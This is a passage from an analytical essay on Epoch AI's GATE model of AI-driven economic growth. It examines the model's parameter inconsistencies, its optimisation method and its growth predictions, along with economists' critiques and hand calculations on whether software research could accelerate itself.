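| Starting software budget | $5 billion in the table, $10 billion in the text heading | $5 billion, which is 50,000 salaries of $100,000 and gives θ = 0.0307 |
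| λ for software | 0.0625 in the table, 0.14 in the text | 0.14 |
| Software ceiling | 10⁴ in the table, 10⁵ in the text heading | Undecided by θ; the documentation has 10⁴ |
| FLOP gap | 0.55 in the table, 0.52 in the text heading | 0.55 |
| Price of an H100 | $30,000 in the main text, $40,000 in the appendix | Either one rounds to 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar |

The error in λ looks like a swap between the default and the lower end of the range. The software table gives a range of "0.14 to 1" and a default of 0.0625, while the hardware table gives a lower end of 0.0625 and a default of 0.14. The lower end is 0.0625 because it multiplies 0.25 for labour by 0.25 for the effect of money on labour.

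Calibration cannot determine the ceiling because the brake equals 1 at the start whatever the ceiling is. But after a hundredfold gain, a ceiling of 10⁵ would cut growth by 40 percent instead of by half.

The default hardware ceiling is based on 4-bit numbers, but the starting efficiency is based on the H100's 16-bit speed. Epoch estimates that the best possible chip of the present type could do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, or 3 × 10¹⁴ with the more precise 16-bit numbers. It works out the 16-bit figure but then uses the 4-bit one in the formula. Using 16-bit numbers throughout would lower the ceiling to about 10²², leaving room for four tenfold improvements instead of the default's five. The formula also spreads the computation over a service life of ten years, while GATE's depreciation rate implies a little over three. Using the shorter life would raise the ceiling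 again by a factor of three. Both adjusted ceilings are well within Epoch's range.

### The compute that full automation takes

Appendix D ends with the two settings that connect this research to automation. One is the training compute needed to automate every task, set at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. Epoch took this value from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation needed for transformative AI from biological comparisons such as the human brain and evolution. The range runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a factor of a hundred million.

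The software ceiling limits how much effective compute can come from better algorithms. Even when software efficiency reaches a ceiling of 10⁴, a training run of 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP takes 10³²·⁵ physical FLOP, not counting any contribution from inference. Raising the ceiling to 10⁵ would cut the physical FLOP needed by a factor of ten.

The other setting, the FLOP gap, determines how far below full automation AI starts to take over new tasks. GATE expresses it as a fraction of the 10.8 tenfold steps between the largest training run at the start and the one needed for full automation. Epoch assumes that AI will begin to automate more of the economy after roughly a decade of scaling at current trends, at about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. That leaves six steps, so the FLOP gap is 6 divided by 10.8, or about 0.55. With the stray value of 0.52, new automation would begin only with a training run about twice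 as large.

Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the gap and offers a range of 0.4 to 0.8. It names both of these settings, along with the returns to hardware and software research, as the ones that most affect the model's results.

### Newer evidence on the pace of software

GATE's starting rate of 70 percent means that the same amount of computation does 1.7 times as much after a year. Most estimates are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three and converts them all to halving times of between 6 and 8 months: Epoch's halving time of 8 months; a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about a fourfold gain per year; and about a threefold gain per year from a study of the prices of open models.

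Anson Ho went further that same month in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is about 10 times a year, including training after the initial run, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. GATE's default falls just below that interval. Ho does not put much weight on his own number. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their error bars. Parker Whitfill has argued that one of Ho's earlier papers may overstate growth by up to a factor of nine because it assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time.

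A still higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, finds the model that reached it with the least training compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This rate applies to repeating something that AI can already do. Developers who are catching up can save a great deal of compute by training on the output of a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model cannot do. GATE models the automation of tasks that no AI has done before, so the catch-up rate is probably too fast for S.

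Evidence on the other side comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together these explained less than a factor of 10, and a survey of other innovations added less than another factor of 10. Converting these totals to annual rates over 11 years gives about 2.5 times a year for the full gain and at most about 1.5 for the part the innovations explain. GATE's 1.7 falls between the two.

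Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. GATE's single efficiency number leaves out this difference. In one comparison that Ho describes, a modern transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, although the experiments stopped around 10¹⁸. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the research from MIT FutureTech, such innovations account for most of the decade's gains.

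This affects θ directly, because Epoch AI attributes all of the starting growth to $5 billion of research. If part of that growth came from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, the research produced less than θ implies, and the same research would yield less once training runs stopped growing. The finding rests on small experiments and a long extrapolation, so it is a reason to try a lower starting rate alongside the higher ones. There is still a case for several-fold progress. As Epoch AI points out, models improved over the year before Ho's article without much growth in training compute, and better data probably explains that more easily than scale does.

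### What counts as research spending

GATE's documentation counts higher-quality data as part of software research, but its $5 billion budget covers only researchers' pay. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that laboratories spend heavily on data, and points to Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that label data for AI developers. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from the big laboratories. Adding the laboratories' payments to these two companies would raise GATE's budget by up to 40 percent. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for training their models.

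Computing costs far more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. It is also about eight times GATE's $5 billion starting budget for all the world's software research. The figure does not separate research from training and serving customers, so it cannot simply replace the $5 billion. But if Anthropic spent one-eighth of the annual total on experiments, they would cost as much as all the salaries in GATE.

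The same figure gives some sense of how quickly the compute defaults have aged. GATE starts with $200 billion a year of investment in chips, based on the roughly $50 billion a quarter that the major AI companies spent in 2024. Anthropic's bill would be a fifth of that, although some of it may pay for rented machines that another company bought. GATE's defaults describe the start of 2025, so higher spending in 2026 does not prove them wrong. To start a run from a later date, a user has to update the chip stock, the largest training run and the research budgets together, and reset software efficiency to 1.

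### Refitting the equation

A larger starting budget lowers θ. If the world already spends $50 billion to get growth of 70 percent, each dollar achieves less than if $5 billion bought the same growth, and there is less room to speed up growth by spending more. The last column shows software growth if the planner immediately raised research spending to 1 percent of world output, or $1.1 trillion a year.

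| Starting software budget | θ for 70% growth | Growth at $1.1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.0307 | 149% |
| $10 billion | 0.0279 | 135% |
| $25 billion | 0.0245 | 119% |
| $50 billion | 0.0222 | 108% |

These are hand calculations from equation 4 at the starting level of efficiency, before fishing-out and the brake reduce growth. A tenfold error in the budget changes θ by 28 percent and removes about half of the possible acceleration. The effect is fairly modest because λ is small. With λ at 0.4, the same jump in spending would multiply growth by 8.6 if spending started at $5 billion and by 3.4 if it started at $50 billion.

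θ rises in proportion to the starting growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 8 months, starting growth is 183 percent a year and θ is 0.080. If efficiency grows 10 times a year, which is Ho's figure, starting growth is 900 percent and θ is 0.395. Every later growth rate, at any given budget and level of efficiency, rises by the same factor as θ.

But the other defaults would not sustain such a fast start. After one year at 10 times, software has covered a quarter of the distance to the default ceiling, and fishing-out has more than halved growth. On a constant budget, software therefore improves only about 4.2 times in the second year. Keeping the gain at 10 times would take a budget roughly 1,500 times as large, about $7.5 trillion. (This again uses one-year steps and the paper's φ.) After four years at 10 times a year, software would reach the ceiling. Someone who believes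 Ho's estimate and expects the pace to last therefore needs a much higher ceiling, a larger λ or a smaller φ, as well as a larger θ.

The estimated returns may have to change too, because they are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whom Epoch AI cites, object that some well-known estimates assume software efficiency only triples each year. Assuming a tenfold yearly gain instead roughly doubles the estimated returns, if the record of research effort stays the same. GATE's value of 1.25 draws partly on chess and computer vision, so this correction doesn't apply to it directly. Counting data and computing costs as well as salaries in research effort would lower the returns if those costs have grown faster than salaries.

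## Running the model and reading its growth predictions

Running GATE means searching for a single 160-year plan. For each year, the planner sets five shares of output and two shares of effective compute. Each set must add up to 100 percent, which leaves five free choices a year, or 800 over the whole plan. Formulas determine everything else. The model divides workers evenly among the tasks that AI can't do, and the size of the training run determines the best way to divide inference compute among the tasks that AI can do.

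### Searching for the best plan

Gradient descent adjusts the 800 numbers to raise a score, which Appendix C of *GATE* defines as the household's benefit from consumption, added up over the years:

V = Σ e^(−(β − n)(t − 1)) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, β is the discount rate (5 percent by default) and n is population growth (0.25 percent). The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value (1.45 by default).

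These defaults explain much of why the planner invests so heavily. By a hand calculation that ignores discounting, cutting consumption by a quarter for one year lowers the household's utility about as much as six months of doubled consumption would raise it. A planner who expects AI to multiply consumption for decades will therefore readily accept the cut. The 5 percent default for β may even be too high. Epoch took it from the rates at which governments discount future consumption, and those rates usually allow for people being richer later, which η already does in GATE. With ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, removing the overlap would put β near 2 percent, and the planner would invest even more.

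The program solves for 160 years, but Epoch typically keeps only the first 80, because a planner who knew that the world ended in year 80 would stop investing shortly before then and consume everything. Discounting makes the distant years nearly irrelevant, since year 80 counts for about 2 percent as much as year 1, and year 160 for about 0.05 percent. Epoch tried longer horizons and found negligible changes.

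The search can still stop at a local optimum and miss the best solution, because the program only accepts changes that improve the result. When consumption is already high, raising it further also adds little utility. With η at 1.45, a tenfold rise in consumption brings 65 percent of the benefit that any rise could bring, so little improvement remains for the program to find in the later decades.

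Epoch built in two checks. The first solves the problem again with a much cruder plan, such as one set of choices for all the years before automation and another for the years during it. If the crude plan scores higher than the 800-number plan, the search has failed. The second replaces the score with one that flattens less at high consumption and tests whether the resulting plan also does better on the original score. Neither check proves that the program has found the best plan. The appendix still contains a drafting note to describe how the program avoids minor peaks, but no description follows.

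That leaves the nudge test, which Epoch AI recommended especially for results that look odd. If raising λ from 0.14 to 0.141 moved full automation by ten years, the search would probably be the cause. *GATE* names three settings that need extra care: η, the FLOP gap and the substitution parameter, which controls how much scarce tasks hold back the rest.

Some unevenness may come from how the program divides up work. It assigns digital workers on a grid of 20 points, each representing 5 percent of all tasks. At the default settings, the next point becomes automatable whenever AI's training grows by a factor of about 2.2. Golub found the playground's curves too jagged and suggested smoothing them. Smoothing would make the charts easier to read but would also hide a symptom that users need to see.

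### The growth that Epoch reports

In a default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Benzell and Fradkin (2025) singled out this number in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast on the economics of AI, and Potlogea and Ho confirm it. They also ran the model with all three of its optional settings for slowing growth turned on: a wedge that makes research look less rewarding, uncertainty about how far automation can go, and workers who never change task.

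| Result | Default run | With brakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in the first year | 24% of world output, or $25 trillion | About 15% (wedge and uncertainty only) |
| Growth in 2027 | 23% | Not reported |
| Growth when AI can do 30% of tasks | Can exceed 20% | Not reported |
| Growth when AI can do 40% of tasks | Not reported | 12% |
| Growth passes 30% a year | When AI can do 50 to 70% of tasks | Around full automation |

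The percentages of tasks cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for all of them. At 12 percent growth, the whole world economy would be growing as fast as the East Asian economies did in their best years of the twentieth century.

Epoch's launch post, *GATE*, gives wider ranges. It puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent, or 6 to 60 percent a year. The speed-up takes about a decade, and even with modest returns to research, the world gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The post puts first-year AI investment at 20 percent of world output, compared with the 24 percent that Potlogea and Ho gave three months later.

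Users could also load ready-made low, median and high settings, based on the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimates for each parameter. *GATE* gives no growth figures for these settings. The low and high settings would not give a 90 percent range for growth, because they make many parameters extreme at once. If ten parameters varied independently, the chance of all ten falling at or below their 5th percentile would be about one in ten trillion.

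### Why growth comes so early

A rough calculation from the paper's equations shows how automation can rise within two years in the default run. If the planner spends $20 trillion on chips in 2025, starting from a stock of 10²⁸ FLOP per year, the stock ends the year 5.8 times as large, even after the steep penalty for fast expansion. Software improves by 70 percent over the same period, which brings effective compute to about 10²⁹. If half of this goes to training throughout 2026, the largest training run reaches 5 × 10²⁸, and extra inference can raise its equivalent size to 1.6 × 10³¹. By equation 13, which converts compute into a share of tasks, AI can then do about 20 percent of all work, up from 10 percent.

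Even with a budget of only $200 billion, Epoch's estimate of real spending at the start, the same steps give about 5 × 10³⁰, which is already past the threshold for new automation. Most of the jump comes from putting half of the world's usable AI compute into a single training run. Real developers have used far smaller shares. *GATE* cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took about 0.01 percent of the world's computing resources.

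Benzell raised a related objection on the podcast. Rival laboratories repeat each other's training, so he would divide GATE's training figures among the five leading laboratories. In the $20 trillion example, this would reduce the result to 3 × 10³⁰, which is at the threshold. He suspected that the delay might be only a year, because compute grows so fast in the model.

The table shows how much output rises when AI takes over another 10 percent of tasks, according to equation 28. These hand calculations assume unlimited digital workers for every automated task and no change in ordinary capital, so they leave out the extra growth from new buildings and machines.

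| Substitution parameter ρ | Do people change task? | From 10% to 20% of tasks | From 20% to 30% | From 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Yes | 58% | 68% | 1,393% |
| −0.65 (default) | Yes | 21% | 25% | 214% |
| −0.65 (default) | No | 13% | 14% | 100% |
| −5 | Yes | 10% | 11% | 72% |
| −5 | No | 1.5% | 1.8% | 9% |

With the default settings, a world that automates another tenth of its tasks each year grows by a little over 20 percent a year. Growth of 23 percent in 2027 requires only about that pace of automation. The last column shows why growth keeps rising as automation continues. When AI goes from doing 80 percent of tasks to 90 percent, people concentrate on half as many tasks as before, and this scarce work gets done twice as fast.

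### What moves growth most

Epoch has published few growth figures for different values of the settings it considers most influential. The figures below therefore come from a handful of playground runs by the podcast's hosts and from calculations using the model's equations.

The compute needed for full automation has by far the widest range. At the default, training compute has to grow by 10.8 orders of magnitude from the first training run. Extra inference can cover 2.5 of these, and using the entire starting compute stock for training for a year covers another 2.3. The remaining 6 or so must come from better software and more or better chips. That remainder is only 2.5 at the low end of Epoch's range and 10.5 at the high end.

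Benzell tried the high end and still got world growth of 10 percent a year within ten years. In what he called his super-pessimistic version, growth reached 10 percent in 2030. He concluded that no settings he could enter in the playground produced an ordinary future. He thought a model for planning should at least allow for a world in which AI does not take off.

The FLOP gap determines when AI starts to take over new tasks. A smaller gap delays the start but makes automation faster afterwards, and this is easy to get backwards. Fradkin lowered the gap from 0.55 to 0.40, which moved the surge in output from 2027 to 2028 and made full automation slightly later. He found it suspicious that a number nobody knows could shift the results so much. But 0.40 raises the starting threshold about fortyfold, and the delay is only one year mostly because compute grows so fast in a default run. At 0.8,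 the other end of Epoch's range, the first training run is already past the threshold once the contribution from inference is included, and AI can do 13.5 percent of tasks at the start instead of 10 percent.

Potlogea and Ho report that making bottlenecks much stronger through the substitution parameter usually doesn't prevent a large acceleration in the first five years. The table is consistent with this when workers move freely between tasks. Even with the parameter at −5, each additional tenth of tasks automated adds about 10 percent to output. But when bottlenecks are strong and workers don't move between tasks, output barely responds until automation is nearly complete. The published run with all the growth-slowing options turned on doesn't test this combination, because it leaves the substitution parameter at its default.

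Adjustment costs matter less over a single year. With $20 trillion of spending, the chip stock grows to 11.7 times its size if the cost exponent is 3 and to 3.8 times if it is 5. The difference is half an order of magnitude, or about 7 percentage points of automation at the default FLOP gap. This difference grows if the planner keeps expanding for several years.

Research settings have more influence later, when the easy gains from using a bigger share of existing chips are gone. Of the 6 tenfold steps that remain, software can provide at most 4 at its default ceiling, so chips must provide at least 2. If the software ceiling were 50-fold, the bottom of Epoch's range, chips would have to provide more than 4 steps, a 20,000-fold increase in physical compute. At the top of the range, software could provide all 6, given enough time and research funding.

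### A gentle brake on research

The research wedge stands for the fact that companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. It uses a number, ξ, with a default of 8 and a range from 2 to 20. The planner believes that research works as though the world had spent only R/ξ dollars on it instead of R:

believed growth = θ · S^(−φ) · (R / ξ)^λ

What decides the budget is the marginal return, meaning the growth that one more dollar of research seems to add. Differentiating the formula gives:

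believed marginal return = θ · λ · S^(−φ) · (R / ξ)^(λ − 1) · (1 / ξ)

Equations 31 and 32 in *GATE* leave out the final factor, 1/ξ. Without it, the wedge would do the opposite of what Epoch intended. Because returns diminish, a planner who underestimates spending would overestimate the return on the next dollar. With ξ at 10 and λ at 0.14, the printed equation makes research look 7.2 times more rewarding than it is. The surrounding text describes a lower return, so the missing factor is probably a slip in the paper, and the program may not have the same error.

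With the factor restored, the believed return equals the true one multiplied by ξ^(−λ). The next table gives the reduction.

| Wedge ξ | λ = 0.14 (default) | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| 8 (default) | 25% | 56% | 88% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 34% | 70% | 95% |

A wedge of 10 means that companies keep a tenth of the benefit only when λ is 1. At the default λ, it lowers the perceived return by 28 percent. If the value of progress stayed the same, the planner would cut software research spending by 31 percent, and software growth would fall from 70 to about 66 percent a year. A company that kept only a tenth of the benefit would cut its spending by 93 percent, and growth would fall to 48 percent. To produce that cut with GATE's wedge, ξ would have to be about 14 million.

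Potlogea and Ho report that a wedge of 10 barely changes AI investment in 2025, and they count this among the reasons to think the model's growth is robust. It is weak support, because the wedge is mild at the default λ and never applies to spending on chips. A stronger version of the wedge might still leave growth high, since small values of λ make progress insensitive to research budgets, but Epoch's published run doesn't settle whether it would.

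The planner also never corrects its false belief about research. The program finds the best plan under that belief, then calculates the results of following that plan when research works as well as it really does. The plan stays the same even though efficiency comes out higher than the planner expected year after year.

### Uncertainty with a known ending

The uncertainty brake has a larger effect. It lets the planner assign probabilities to several futures in which automation stops partway. In the run by Potlogea and Ho, the planner assigns a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it will eventually do all of them. Adding this uncertainty to the wedge lowers first-year AI investment from 24 to 15 percent of world output, which is still more than $16 trillion.

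The two futures look identical until AI automates 30 percent of tasks, which takes roughly 7 × 10³¹ effective FLOP with the default settings. Beyond 30 percent, the planner rules out the pessimistic future and treats full automation as certain.

That certainty is always correct, because Epoch requires full automation to happen in the model's actual future. Users can make the planner doubt this, but they can't simulate a future in which automation stops early. The planner also knows how much compute each further task will take for as long as automation continues. The brake therefore shows the effect of doubting an outcome that the model guarantees, and it is little guide to the returns on investment in a world where automation might stall at 30 percent.

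### What economists object to

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimates. Both expected very capable AI but doubted that it could change measured output so quickly. Fradkin pointed to housing, politics and clinical trials. Benzell supposed that AI able to do any desk job arrived the next day, and that a quarter of all work could be done remotely. Growth of 20 percent would then require automating practically all of that work at once, before anyone had time to build robots or reinvest the proceeds.

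If workers don't change tasks, GATE's equations support this arithmetic, and raising the automated share of tasks from 10 to 25 percent raises output by 20 percent. The default run produces a larger increase because it assumes that displaced workers start useful new work immediately and that companies adopt AI as soon as it is worth using. Benzell and Fradkin's argument is therefore strongest against the growth predicted for the first few years of a run, because a delay of two or three years in adoption would remove most of that growth.

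They also doubted that one number could describe how well every pair of tasks substitutes for each other. Benzell asked how anyone would measure it for trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He advised users to choose strong bottlenecks, since the few tasks that nothing can replace hold an economy back. Golub objected that the number shouldn't stay constant, because an AI that first does routine work for experienced professionals makes them more valuable, while a later one might supervise or replace them. In the calculations from equation 28, moving this number from −0.65 to −5 halves the gain from early automation if people change tasks freely. In *GATE*, Epoch describes its treatment as quite simplified and also expects the real pattern to change over time.

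Golub considered the planner a reasonable start, but it drew harsher criticism on the podcast. Benzell had told Epoch a year earlier to let users set the saving rate. Governments can raise or lower saving through deficits, and automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. The model can't show either effect because it represents the whole world as a single household. Epoch lists models with real markets as future work.

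Golub also asked what would happen if the growth in software efficiency turned out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. GATE already includes such a curve. With a constant budget and no fishing-out, the brake from equation 5 makes efficiency follow a Gompertz curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. With the default ceiling, efficiency rises fastest when it reaches about 3,700. The answer to Golub's question therefore depends mainly on the ceiling, for which Epoch has only rough arguments.

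The model largely omits regulation. *GATE* suggests that users could cap the size of training runs or tax chips, but it leaves rules that keep AI out of particular jobs, such as those of judges and lawyers, to a later version. If the law reserved a fifth of all tasks for people, and ordinary capital stayed fixed, automating the rest could still multiply output by 12 at the default substitution parameter, or by about 3 if the parameter were −5. A permanent ban on AI in some jobs would thus limit growth but not prevent a boom. Slow approval of AI in *every* job could matter more over the next decade, and GATE has no setting for it. The model is therefore least useful to people who want to know what a world with capable AI and ordinary institutions would look like.

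Potlogea and Ho reply to sceptics that the model is also criticised from the other side, by AI researchers who find it far too conservative. They also worry that adding one bottleneck after another would amount to forcing the model to produce a result chosen in advance. This is a fair warning about method, but the point about criticism from both sides would be stronger if the errors cancelled out, and they probably affect different years. Leaving out regulation, the lack of robots and slow adoption makes the early growth figures too high, while the omissions that concern those AI researchers would matter more later.

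### The technology that never improves

The largest omission on that other side is general technological progress, since GATE holds productivity (the output from given amounts of labour and capital) constant. Fradkin gave the example of an AI that decides when to switch a factory's heating on and off. It replaces almost no labour, but the factory uses less energy for the same output, a gain that GATE leaves out.

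With constant productivity, adding buildings and machines brings smaller and smaller gains, so an economy in GATE that never automated anything new would eventually grow only as fast as its population, at 0.25 percent a year. The actual world economy has grown at about 3 percent. GATE therefore adds the growth from automation to a baseline near zero, whereas in reality ordinary progress would presumably continue alongside automation.

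The effect of AI on research could be much larger. Once AI can do every task in GATE, doubling the chips and ordinary capital doubles output, and the growth rate tends to level off. If some of the digital workers also did general research, the same chips and capital would produce more each year. The extra output would pay for more digital researchers, and the growth rate could keep rising. Epoch left general research out of the model to avoid this hyperbolic growth.

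So GATE may underestimate growth in the years around and after full automation. It is less clear that the omission makes the figure for 2027 too low. New drugs need trials and new machines need factories, so even very good automated research would take time to raise output.

### Predictions against events

The investment prediction was the first that anyone could check. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho compared the $25 trillion that the planner would spend that year with the largest commitments of the time, such as the $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The prediction was 50 times the Stargate commitment. It was also about 625 times Anthropic's spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, which was nearly $40 billion at an annual rate.

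Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap. Investors may fear regulation or special taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will be cheap enough for physical work, or copy each other. The value at stake is large, since the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho infer from this that the world is probably investing too little in AI. They accept that investors may see something the model lacks, and this possibility deserves at least equal weight. The model's planner knows that full automation is coming, can pool half the world's compute in one training run, and can put AI to work without delay. An investor with none of these advantages could sensibly spend far less.

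GATE predicts world growth of 23 percent in 2027, almost eight times the recent average of 3 percent. A miss would reveal little about the rest of the model, because the prediction depends on investment that never took place. A better test would start from the chips, training runs and research budgets of late 2026 and use the investment that companies actually make. GATE can't currently do this, since the program always calculates investment itself. Benzell's proposal to let users set the saving rate would be a first step, but they would also need to set the share of saving that goes to AI.

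## Testing whether software research can outrun hardware

The software equation in GATE is simple enough to test with a pocket calculator. A growing research budget speeds software progress up, fishing-out slows it down, and the pace holds steady only when the two cancel. Well below the ceiling, this happens when:

growth of software efficiency = (λ / φ) × growth of research spending

With the defaults in *GATE*, the ratio λ/φ is 0.14/0.32 for software, or 0.44. For hardware it is 0.14/0.0769, or 1.82. If both research budgets grow by 10 percent a year, software efficiency ends up growing by about 4.4 percent a year and hardware efficiency by about 18 percent. (These and the other GATE figures below are hand calculations from the paper's equations and defaults. Epoch does not report them.)

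The scaling factor θ does not appear in this rule. A higher θ makes software better in every year but does not change its long-run growth rate. The dispute over whether algorithms now improve 1.7 times or 10 times a year therefore matters for the long run only if it changes the estimate of λ/φ.

Software starts ahead, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, compared with every 2.5 years for hardware. But on a constant budget, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 20 percent for software and only 5 percent for hardware. With constant budgets and the default ceilings, hardware is improving faster than software after about six years. By then, software efficiency has risen about 7.5-fold and hardware about 4.5-fold.

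Long-run progress in GATE depends mainly on hardware research. Hardware's fourfold advantage over software is the same whether φ comes from the paper or from Epoch's documentation, because both start from estimated returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Hardware research improves only new chips, but this drawback fades as old chips wear out.

### What a bigger budget buys

At the default λ, spending more on software research does little to make up for the time it takes to build hardware. Raising the software budget tenfold, from the initial $5 billion a year to $50 billion, makes progress 1.38 times as fast, so software efficiency doubles in a little under 12 months instead of 16. Spending a tenth of world output, about $11 trillion a year, makes progress 2.9 times as fast as at the start, and spending all of it would make progress about 4 times as fast.

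Those figures apply on the first day, before fishing-out has had any effect. The next table gives the yearly budget needed to hold software growth at 70 percent after software has improved.

| Gain in software so far | Paper's φ, no ceiling | Paper's φ, default ceiling | Documentation's φ, default ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $970 billion | $7.5 trillion | $250 billion |
| 100-fold | $186 trillion | $26,000 trillion | $28 trillion |

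At 70 percent a year, software reaches a hundredfold gain in less than nine years. Ignoring the ceiling, the planner would then need to spend $186 trillion a year, well above current world output, to keep progress from slowing. With the ceiling, it would need to spend about 240 times world output, because the ceiling halves the growth rate at that point and, with λ at 0.14, doubling a growth rate takes about 140 times as much spending.

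The last column shows how much the results depend on φ, for which the paper and the documentation imply different defaults. With the lower value, the budget after a hundredfold gain is about a quarter of today's world output. That would be absurd in the present economy, but not in one that AI has made several times larger.

Even with constant spending of $5 billion a year, software improves a hundredfold in about 30 years, using the paper's φ and the default ceiling. Spending a tenth of today's world output every year from the start shortens this to about 10 years. A one-time jump in spending shortens the wait, but software progress can accelerate only if the budget keeps growing. The obvious source of that growth is the better software itself.

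### Freezing the chips

To test whether software progress can sustain itself, suppose the number and quality of chips stay fixed, AI can already do every task, and the planner spends a constant share of output on software research. Better software lets the same chips run more digital workers, who add to output, and the same share of that added output goes to software research.

Say that a 1 percent gain in software raises output by ε percent. It then raises the growth rate of software by about λ × ε percent through the budget and lowers it by φ percent through fishing-out. Leaving the ceiling aside for the moment, software speeds up only if:

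λ × ε > φ

The response ε depends on whether ordinary capital, meaning buildings and machines, has time to grow. Once AI does all the work, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of digital workers. Labour has an exponent of 0.65 in GATE's production function, so doubling the workers with the same buildings and machines raises output by 57 percent, which corresponds to an ε of 0.65. If the planner has time to expand buildings and machines in line with output, output doubles and ε is 1.

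The table shows the test for three values of λ, with φ at the paper's default of 0.32. The last column assumes the loop starts with software efficiency at 1.

| λ | ε | λ × ε | Without a ceiling | With the default ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (default) | 0.65 | 0.09 | Slows down | Slows down |
| 0.14 (default) | 1 | 0.14 | Slows down | Slows down |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.26 | Slows down | Slows down |
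| 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | Speeds up | Slows down |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Speeds up | Speeds up until a 480-fold gain |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Speeds up | Speeds up until a 2,300-fold gain |

GATE's default parameters fail this test by a wide margin. Even when capital adjusts, doubling software raises its growth rate by only 10 percent through the larger budget, while fishing-out, the growing difficulty of finding improvements, lowers it by 20 percent. To pass, output would have to rise by 2.3 percent for every 1 percent gain in software, but in GATE it rises by at most 1 percent once AI does every task.

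The response can be higher shortly before full automation, because better software then opens up new tasks as well as adding workers. Suppose digital workers are unlimited, ordinary capital is fixed and the training run grows in step with software. A 1 percent gain in software then raises output by 0.13 percent when AI does 20 percent of all tasks, 0.5 percent when it does 80 percent, and 1.1 percent when it does 90 percent. The model's default settings would pass the test once AI does about 95 percent of tasks. The assumption of unlimited workers is also least safe at that point, because the hardest tasks take the most computation per worker.

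It is reasonable to test a λ of 0.4, Epoch's figure before it adjusted for higher salaries and weaker recruits, because adding AI researchers would not raise salaries and each new copy would be as capable as the first. But they would need chips to run on, and a bigger budget cannot buy more chips while the stock is fixed.

The result also depends on what stays fixed when a user raises λ. The documentation fixes the returns λ/φ at 1.25, so raising λ also raises φ, and the test becomes 1.25 × ε > 1. At every value of λ, this test fails when capital is fixed and passes narrowly when capital adjusts. Two people could therefore both say that they ran GATE with its default settings for software research and disagree about whether the loop sustains itself.

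### How the ceiling ends it

Including the ceiling settles that disagreement. The brake on software growth gets stronger as efficiency rises, so the loop has to beat it as well as fishing-out. With S for software efficiency and ln for the natural logarithm, differentiating equation 5 gives the condition:

λ × ε − φ > 1 / ln(ceiling / S)

With a ceiling of 10,000, the right-hand side starts at 0.11 and rises to 0.22 after a hundredfold gain and 0.43 after a thousandfold gain. The left-hand side is 0.08 with λ at 0.4 and capital adjusting, and 0.028 with the documentation's defaults, so software growth slows from the first day in both cases.

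A λ of 1, the top of Epoch's range, does produce an acceleration. Software growth climbs to about 2.5 times its starting rate if capital is fixed, or about 31 times if capital adjusts, before the ceiling on software efficiency slows it. Without a ceiling, software efficiency would become infinite in finite time in both cases, which economists call a singularity.

Even these two cases are optimistic about software progress, because they start the loop before any software gains have been made. In a GATE run, software has usually improved a great deal before AI can do every task. If the loop started after a thousandfold gain, software progress would accelerate only if λ were 1 and capital adjusted, and only one more tenfold gain would be possible.

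With λ at 0.4 and capital adjusting, software progress would speed up at first if the ceiling were raised above about 270,000, which is well within Epoch's range.

### Letting hardware grow again

When the planner can buy chips again, the economy can keep growing at a steady rate after full automation, even if algorithms stop improving. At that point, doubling chips and ordinary capital doubles output, which can pay for the next doubling.

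Better technology then raises that rate. If a dollar buys chips that do twice the work, the same share of output adds more digital workers each year. The larger economy pays for more research, the research makes chips and software more efficient, and the economy grows faster. This can continue until efficiency nears its ceilings, even at settings where software progress would slow down if chips were held fixed. The steep cost of expanding chip production slows the process but doesn't prevent it.

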